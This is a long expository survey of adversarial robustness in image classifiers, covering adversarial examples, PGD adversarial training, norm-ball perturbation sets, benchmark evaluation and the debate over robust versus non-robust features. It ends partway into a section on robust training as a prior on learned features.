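# Adversarially Robust Features, Human-Aligned Models and the Choice of Perturbation Set

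## Adversarial examples and the robust training objective, 2013 to 2018

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it err. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that these networks can fail on changes too small for a person to see. The usual remedy is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer searches a set of allowed changes, called the perturbation set, for the one that most increases the model's error, and then trains the model on the altered image.

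Adversarial training began as a security measure. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proposed also using it to shape the features a model learns. A model that must give the same answer under every perturbation in a chosen set cannot rely on features those perturbations destroy. If people ignore the same perturbations, the model's features should become closer to human ones. Whether they do depends on the set, which has usually been a small ball around each image, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of it.

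### What a classifier computes

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A deep network transforms this list, x, layer by layer, and the output of its second-to-last layer is a much shorter list called the representation, R(x). The final layer is a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies every entry of R(x) by a weight and adds up the products, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The features a model uses are therefore those that R(x) encodes and that the final layer's weights take into account.

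Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error small:

min over θ of E[L(x, y; θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. E is the average over the distribution the images come from, or in practice over the training set.

### Adversarial examples

This objective does not constrain what the model does on images that are close to the training images but not among them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied, with changes that were hard to see. The AlexNet classifier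 labelled one set of photographs correctly before the changes and labelled them all "ostrich" afterwards. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The adversarial examples also carried over to other models. Images built to fool one digit classifier made another err on 2% to 87% of them, depending on the pair. Some fooled networks that shared no training images with the original. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later reported single changes that each fooled a network when added to most natural images and also worked on other networks,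 which a quirk of one training run is unlikely to explain.

Computer security researchers had arrived at much the same method. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) considered an attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF file past a detector. The attacker lowers the detector's score by gradient descent, and whenever the altered file is further than a fixed distance from the original, moves it back to the boundary. The distance stood for the attacker's effort, and Biggio and colleagues thought the right measure depended on the application. In a PDF, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. Szegedy and colleagues instead kept changes small because an imperceptible change does not normally alter what an image shows. A limit on distance can therefore represent how much effort an attacker can make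 or how large a change people fail to notice, and there is no reason to expect the two to coincide.

### The robust objective and the norm balls

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence into a single formula:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

The new symbols are δ, a change to the image with one number for each pixel value, and Δ, the perturbation set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any change in Δ can cause, computed separately for each image. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible. If the loss is close to zero for every change in Δ, no attack confined to Δ can fool the model.

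The formula keeps y fixed while δ varies, which assumes that no perturbation in Δ changes the correct answer. The formula includes no way to check this assumption.

In most of this literature Δ is a norm ball, meaning all changes δ up to a size ε. The ℓ2 ball limits the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ ball limits only the largest entry in absolute value, so every pixel value may change by up to ε at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the sizes that have become standard for CIFAR-10, which are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The latter is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

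A small calculation shows why such changes can do so much. Take a linear classifier that works directly on the 3,072 pixel values, with two classes and a score whose sign decides between them. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that an image has a score of 0.5, on the correct side of zero. The attacker lowers each pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these moves shifts the score by only about 0.0003. There are 3,072 of them, though, and they all push the same way, so the total is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their ℓ1 norm):

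8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

The score falls from 0.5 to about −0.46 and the label flips. (This ignores pixels already at the end of their range.) If the attacker had chosen the direction of each move at random, most of the moves would have cancelled and the typical shift would have been about 0.017. With the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, the worst possible shift is the radius times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, about 0.28, which is too small to flip the label, so whether the classifier is robust on this image depends on the perturbation set.

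In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because small changes to many pixels add up. The total effect on the model's output grows with the number of pixels, even when the largest change to any one pixel, ε, stays fixed. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and with ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99%. To a human observer, the added pattern did not look related to 3s and 7s.

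They also thought that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply, but this is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model and helps explain how small changes add up in a deep network, though that explanation is probably incomplete.

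### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The worst change to a deep network's input can't be calculated directly from its weights, so one has to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, called the fast gradient sign method. They used the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss, then moved every value by the full ε in that direction. They trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered images, which cut a digit classifier's failure rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the failure rate at 86.2%. They also noticed that the adversarially trained model's weights were more localised and easier to interpret, an early sign of what others would study from 2018 on.

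A single-step search turned out to be too weak. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large ε, networks could overfit to the narrow range of images the single step produces and have no resistance to an attack that takes several steps. They instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. For the ℓ∞ ball, one adversarial training update runs as follows.

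1. Draw a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Give each image a random starting change δ inside the ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: cut off any entry of δ that exceeds ε in either direction, and keep the pixels within their legal range.
5. Repeat the move and the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues did so seven times, with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255.
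6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered images with respect to the weights θ, keeping the original labels, and update θ to lower the loss.

For the ℓ2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

The last step might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst δ changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst δ does give a direction that lowers this loss. Its conditions do not hold here, because neural networks contain units with kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This makes it unlikely that gradient methods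 often miss a much worse change nearby, though the researchers acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images. Each of the seven search steps also needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so an update takes roughly eight times as much computing time as an ordinary one. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence, but they object to the computation it requires and its lack of formal guarantees.

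### Why small balls became the default

Researchers chose norm balls in good part for convenience. PGD has to project onto the perturbation set at every step, and for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls the projection is a one-line formula. Nobody has such a formula for the set of all changes a person would not notice. Balls also make comparison easy, because two laboratories that agree on a norm and an ε can attack each other's models under the same conditions and describe the test with a single number.

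Robust training also assumes that a perturbation within ε does not change how people classify an image. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a modest version of this assumption. An image file with 8 bits per colour value discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to such a difference. This is a good argument, but it only covers very small ε. Their own digit experiments used 0.25, which they justified by saying that people can read such digits without difficulty. The standard 8/255 is also well above the precision of an image file. The justification for these larger values rests on human perception, which has to be measured.

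The researchers who set the default perturbation sets knew they were provisional. Mądry and colleagues chose their set to capture perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to future work. Croce and colleagues reused values of ε from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same, and called robustness to small balls necessary but not sufficient. Later experiments with human observers showed how far the balls depart from human judgement.

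### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, and for norm balls the problem is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer. Researchers therefore attack each image and measure the share that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed a change that would fool the model, so the result is an upper bound. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often far below the true value.

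Weak attacks made models look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and others to the loss function. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a thousand doesn't change its answers, but it can make the usual loss so flat that the computed gradient is zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model, where dividing the scores by a constant made the attack effective again.

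Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that does not flatten when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Khan and colleagues count eight defences in the same results that lost more than thirty points.

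RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, though it can also use stronger attacks when someone finds them. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers, classifiers with zero gradients, and those that run an optimisation while classifying, because no standard attack tests them reliably. The best CIFAR-10 entry in early 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at ε = 8/255.

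Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the leaderboard again and reported that the best CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. The model therefore misclassifies about one test image in four, either unaltered or after a change of at most eight brightness steps per colour value. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in this ℓ∞ category date from 2018 to 2024. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard ℓ∞ ball is half as wide (ε = 4/255), but robust accuracy is still lower. The 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% robust accuracy and 73.12% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 53.44% and 87.49% for the CIFAR-10 models.

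## Robust and non-robust features, 2018 to 2019, and later challenges

Adversarially trained models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, even though adversarial training resembles data augmentation, which usually raises accuracy. In data augmentation, a developer adds altered copies of the training images to teach a model what to ignore. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training improved accuracy mainly on handwritten digits and with few training images. With the whole CIFAR-10 training set, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images, while adversarial training gave 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% for ℓ∞ balls of radius 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into each training batch at 8/255 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from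 41.9% to 37.6%.

Their explanation was that ordinary models get some of their accuracy from information that an attacker can easily reverse, and a robust model has to do without that information. They constructed a simple artificial distribution and used it to prove that this can happen.

### A distribution in which robustness costs accuracy

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers. The first, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Because η is small, each of these d numbers is only weakly related to the label.

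With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy will rely on this average.

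Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. That mean is now three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the average has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. Each weak feature has moved by only 6% of its own standard deviation. The same attack fails against x₁, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

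One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. For any classifier, if ε is at least 2η,

standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

where δ is a rate of error and not, as before, a change to an image. The proof rests on the fact that the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Consider an attacked input with label +1 and a correct x₁, and an unattacked input with label −1 and an incorrect x₁. The two look the same, so the classifier must treat them the same way, and whatever it gains on one it loses on the other.

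With p = 0.95, x₁ contradicts the weak features in 5% of unattacked inputs, and in those cases x₁ is wrong. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, x₁ contradicts the weak features in 95% of inputs and is right in those cases, so a classifier that follows x₁ in at most a fifth of them is correct on at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of inputs. The full proof also covers classifiers that predict against both kinds of feature when they agree, which does not help. The limit is 76% at 96% standard accuracy, and it falls by 19 percentage points for each further point of standard accuracy. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves.

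More training data would not help, because the theorem concerns the true distribution rather than a sample from it. The training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed a linear support vector machine for η of at least 4/√d. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both equal to p. Weight on a weak feature contributes η on average, but the attacker can subtract ε, which is at least 2η, so adversarial training sets that weight to zero.

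They saw a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. When they kept few enough pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. So, at least for a linear model, choosing the features in advance can produce robustness.

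### Definitions, and how the ball selects features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary image collections contain many patterns like the weak features above. These patterns predict the label on new images, but people do not notice them and small perturbations can reverse them. To state this precisely, they defined a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1:

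- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the example above, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.9, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The average of the weak features, rescaled to variance one, is slightly more useful without an attack, at 0.95, but falls to −0.95 under attack, where it tends to indicate the wrong label. Because the definition depends on the perturbation set Δ, a feature can be robust under one set and non-robust under another.

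Ilyas and colleagues analyzed how the ℓ2 ball affects what a model learns when each class follows a normal distribution. The two classes have opposite means and the same variances. If the features are independent and there is no attacker, the best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first feature has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative because each feature's class means lie one standard deviation from zero. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, but an attacker can cancel the second feature's signal with a tenth of the change needed to cancel the first's.

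For small ε, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, they proved that robust training learns the same means but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ becomes smaller as ε grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73. The robust classifier uses the two features about equally instead of in a ratio of one to ten. Nothing about how well the features predict the label has changed. The ball alone makes the second feature less attractive, because it measures change in the same units for both.

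### Training on robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues then asked whether ordinary training on images without non-robust features would produce a robust model. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so they used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as a filter. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the robust network's representations of the two images were close. They gave the changed image the label of x. It should contain the features of x that the robust network uses. Whatever remains of the starting image carries no information about the label, because they chose that image at random.

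They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second training set by the same procedure, with a standard network as the filter. All perturbations are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
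| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images, without any adversarial examples, produced a moderately robust network. So no part of the usual training setup, such as the architecture or the optimisation method, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure does not by itself create robustness. The control images look more like their random starting images than like the images whose labels they carry, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

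The experiment still depends on adversarial training, since the filter is itself an adversarially trained network. The new network was also much less robust than the filter, with 48% robust accuracy against the filter's 82% at ε = 0.25. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the loss partly to ordinary overfitting and partly to the difference between robustified and natural images. On robustified test images, the new network had 62% robust accuracy. They attacked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss function, which lowered its accuracy by at most two points. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so 48% is best treated as an upper bound.

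### Training on adversarial targets

In the other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps classify normal images. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong class t, perturbed the image within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 until a standard network classified it as t, and relabelled it as t. To a person, the new training set is mislabelled. For example, a barely altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

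With t chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%. In a stricter test, t followed a fixed rule, so that all images of class 1 were labeled class 2, all images of class 2 were labeled class 3, and so on. A network that learns from what people see in these images would label dogs as the next class, and would get almost all of the original test set wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet.

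These results are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations only exploit accidents in one network's weights, because learning to recognise such accidents would not help a second network classify unperturbed photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations alter patterns that also predict the class in natural images. In the fixed-rule version, the network even relied more on these patterns than on the visible content. Its accuracy was only 16.2% on test images whose labels were shifted by the same rule as in training.

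A repeat of the fixed-rule experiment used perturbations computed against a robust network. The new network then scored 5.8% on the original test set and 65.5% on the test set with shifted labels, so it had learned the visible content under the wrong labels. Small perturbations computed against a robust network evidently do not contain enough information about the target class for a new network to learn it.

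The hypothesis could also explain why adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they were made for. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

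### The published discussion of 2019

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several commentaries on these experiments, along with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the relabelled images contain faint traces of robust features. When the target is random, a robust feature is initially uncorrelated with the new label, so even a slight change towards the target creates a correlation that a network could learn from. Goh trained a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. With random targets, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, so robust features can account for at least some of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.81%, below chance. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features.

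Another objection was that the second network might be copying the first, as a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that it cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It may be learning the same features, but that was their original claim. If those features did not generalise to natural images, a network that had copied them would not generalise either.

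Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples contain useful features. He suspected that ordinary PGD picks them up along the way. When PGD changes a dog into an aeroplane, for instance, it may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. He therefore trained ten additional networks and looked for perturbations that made the target network f give the wrong class while the others kept the right one. The attack minimises

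L(f, x, target class) + average over the other networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the target network on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both attacks. A new network trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of the original test images correctly. One trained on his images classified only 2.5% correctly, so it had learned nothing useful about the target classes. It had learned the visible content instead, with 75.9% accuracy on the shifted labels.

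Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's network learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations in the ℓ∞ case, scoring 40.4% on the shifted labels. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 2.5, the scores were 33.2% on the original labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found a much clearer reliance on the perturbations, using a radius of only 0.5 and a larger network. Networks learned from the perturbations in both sets of experiments, but how much they rely on perturbations rather than visible content seems to depend on the setup.

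Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes by brightness alone, even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped the network's prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, but became fragile because it had to bend its decision boundary around individual mislabelled images.

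Engstrom and colleagues accepted these findings and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not make a model robust as long as the data also contain useful non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models, and that a model trained on them does not generalize to the original test set, which fits their own account of transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) nevertheless describes them as attributing vulnerability purely to the data. They had already rejected that reading in their reply, since a dataset may contain non-robust features that only some architectures can learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives the two kinds of example separate names and reserves "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind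 spots in one particular set of weights.

Nakkiran called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all natural data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a related case by adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows this, but argued that such features cannot explain the fixed-rule experiment. A perturbation would flip only the useless part of the sum, and a network trained on the result would fail on normal images. The experiments are thus stronger evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

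### The superposition account

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features rather than which features the data contain. Interpretability researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units has at most n directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature adds a small false signal to the features whose directions overlap with its own. On normal inputs few features are active at once, so the network can learn a threshold that suppresses these signals.

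An attacker can make the false signals add up by slightly activating many features that each overlap a little with a target feature, which produces a large total effect on the target. The attack on a linear classifier also adds up many small contributions, but here they come from overlapping features inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one.

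Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea in a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The network packs in more features when each one is rarer, so changing how often features are present controls the amount of superposition. They trained 30 such models and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a temporary dip in vulnerability at the stage where pairs of features share a line and point in opposite directions. Training the models on a mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced superposition. In the models they compared in detail, this adversarial training roughly halved the overlap between features.

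This is good causal evidence for the toy model, although changing how often features appear also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis think this should make them underestimate the effect, and the adversarially trained models show the same trend with the inputs held fixed.

The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can count the features in an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few learned directions at a time. They expected this to be harder when there is more superposition. On ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with ℓ2 balls of different sizes, the autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately the more robust the classifier was. Attacks also activated more of the learned directions. In the last stage of the network, an average clean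 image activated about 126 directions and a PGD-attacked image about 351, while single-step attacks hardly changed the number.

Gorton and Lewis write that they can think of no other reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, there are fewer features left to reconstruct, whether or not any of them had overlapped. We would expect the autoencoder results under either account.

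The superposition account also seems, at first sight, to explain the relabelling experiment. On this account, a perturbation towards "cat" activates a mixture of features that interfere with the network's cat features, and a second network can learn something real from that mixture. But the second network starts from scratch and may have a different architecture, so what it learns would apply to natural images only if independently trained networks overlapped their features in similar ways. The non-robust-feature account requires only that the networks learn from the same data.

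Testing which account is right would require changing the amount of superposition in a real image classifier while keeping the training data and task the same. If vulnerability then fell sharply without any loss of predictive features, that would favour superposition. If the network stayed vulnerable after its features no longer overlapped, fragile patterns in the data would be the likelier cause. Gorton and Lewis could not run this test because, they say, there is no method yet for controlling superposition in real models. Superposition can't be the only cause, because the linear classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues analysed are easy to attack even though they have no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

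### Is the accuracy trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be inherent to the data, because no classifier is both accurate and robust on their distribution. Their theorem does not show that the same is true of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar distribution on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training still learns a fragile classifier, because the non-robust feature helps to lower the loss, while adversarial training finds the robust one. Training, rather than the data, also causes the fragility in Nakkiran's example with black and white images.

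Tsipras and colleagues were cautious about treating people's resistance to small perturbations as proof that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. People are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a model limited to the features people use would lose some accuracy on those benchmarks, however it was trained.

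Two other explanations attribute the accuracy lost by robust models to the method, which may use too little data or too small a network. Ilyas and colleagues discuss an earlier theoretical model in which a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input's dimension. With enough data, the loss in accuracy would disappear. The superposition account implies the second explanation, a shortage of capacity. Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so a network that loses superposition to become robust can represent fewer features. They call this trade-off fundamental, but on their account a larger network should be able to recover at least part of the lost accuracy.

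Results on CIFAR-10 since 2017 suggest that much of the early loss of accuracy came from the training method. With the same perturbation ball, the best model in Bunzel's survey beats the robust network of Mądry and colleagues by about six percentage points on unaltered images and almost thirty on attacked ones, even though the leaderboard uses stronger attacks. Both figures could not have risen this far if the images themselves had limited the early results. Gorton and Lewis also cite work that eased the trade-off with additional unlabelled images, which fits the data-shortage explanation. But the best robust model is still less accurate on unaltered images than the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way in 2017, and these results do not show whether more data or larger networks would close the remaining gap.

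Any limit that does come from the data also depends on the perturbation set. In the worked example with 10,000 weak features, an attacker with ε = 0.06 makes the average almost always wrong. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can only shift the average's mean from 0.03y to 0.02y, and a classifier that relies on the average is still right about 97.7% of the time. Relying on x₁ alone would be less accurate, so giving up the weak features would not make the classifier more robust to the smaller set.

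## The 2019 proposal to use robust training as a prior on features

Because the perturbation set determines which features a model learns through adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues described robust training as a prior, an assumption that a developer builds into a model before it learns from any data. Machine learning already relied on such priors. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, on the assumption that moving an object doesn't change what it is.

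### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained to keep its answer under every change in Δ becomes invariant to those changes, meaning that they no longer affect it.
2. People are also invariant to the changes in Δ, for instance when Δ is a small norm ball.
3. The model therefore shares more invariances with people than a standard model does.
4. Sharing these invariances pushes the model towards the features that people use.

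Tsipras and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2018. They expected people to be invariant to small pixel changes "by design", but did not measure whether people are. They also wrote that the right perturbation set Δ depends on the domain and could include rotations, translations or smooth deformations, although they used norm balls themselves. In *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides on this research, Mądry also calls the choice of allowed changes important and then puts it aside. He compares the adversary to a "human critic", but the comparison only works if the adversary makes no change that a person would consider relevant.

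Even if people do ignore every change in Δ, sharing that invariance with them does not mean using the same features. Consider a classifier that uses only the average brightness of a photograph. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, a colour photograph has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 3, which Engstrom and colleagues used, the largest possible shift in the average is

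3/√150,528 ≈ 0.008

or about two of the 255 brightness steps. The classifier is almost completely invariant to Δ, but nobody recognises animals by average brightness. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran into a real case of this. They trained ℓ∞-robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, and the classifiers relied on the background instead of the animal.

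The first premise is also less strict than it seems. The robust objective limits the loss at the model's output, so individual entries of the representation R(x) can still change when the input is perturbed, as long as the final layer gives the correct class the highest score. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect human-like features but doesn't guarantee them, and Engstrom and colleagues claimed only that the model is "encouraged" to use them. They then examined what robust networks had learned.

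### Recovering an image from its representation

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer architecture, on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, a version with nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They trained the robust networks with seven PGD steps per update in the ℓ2 ball of radius 3. These networks were again less accurate on unaltered images, especially on the full ImageNet.

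| Dataset | Network | Unaltered images | Attack with ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

If a representation encodes the features people see, two images with nearly the same representation should look alike. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues used the search with which Ilyas and colleagues had made their robustified images, changing one photograph, x₁, to match the representation of another, x₂:

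min over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

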